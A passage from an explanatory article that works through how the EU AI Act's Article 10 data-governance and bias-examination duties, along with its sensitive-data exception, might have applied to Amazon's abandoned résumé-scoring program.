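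| What Article 10 requires | What it could have meant for Amazon's program |
|---|---|
| Stating what the data are supposed to measure and represent | Amazon would have had to record what its models were learning to predict |
| Data sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used | Résumés mostly from men could pass if most applicants were men |
| Data as free of errors and as complete as possible for the purpose | A record of whom Amazon hired could be accurate even if the decisions were unfair |
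| Examining the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination | Amazon would have had to look for differences in how the records treated men and women |
| Appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Neutralising a few terms might not have been enough |

The article singles out biases in systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. A résumé scorer is such a system if the people it recommends become training examples for its next version.

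A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model may never see the text the model was trained on. European Union law requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's builder needs to comply with the law. It is unclear how much the model's supplier would have to reveal about trillions of words of pretraining text.

Checking for bias often requires data that privacy law restricts. *Article 4a* of the amended EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the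 bias, and record why they needed it.

This permission already applies, so that developers can prepare before the 2027 deadline. It now also covers employers that use high-risk systems and developers of other AI, though the article does not require them to check. National Law Review reported that Europe's data protection authorities had advised keeping such uses strictly necessary and clearly limited.

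Sex is not on the list of sensitive data, so testing for the bias against women that Reuters described would not have needed the exception, though ordinary privacy law would still have applied. A test for racial bias would need it, but the exception does not require applicants to state their race. In the pymetrics records, about 60% had not done so.

Article 10 might not have covered Amazon's program, because the duties fall on a company that puts a system on the market or into service, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the program to evaluate candidates. If the article had applied, a serious examination would probably have found the penalty on "women's", because the word is easy to look up once someone compares men's and women's résumés. The examination would also have left a record of the label, which outsiders still don't have.

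Amazon found the bias by 2015 without a law like Article 10, but it had no reliable way to repair it, and Article 10 does not provide one. The article requires "appropriate measures" but sets no limit like the four-fifths rule and gives no method for dealing with proxies among 50,000 terms. Its most useful requirement for Amazon might have been to write down what the résumés were supposed to measure before training 500 models on them.
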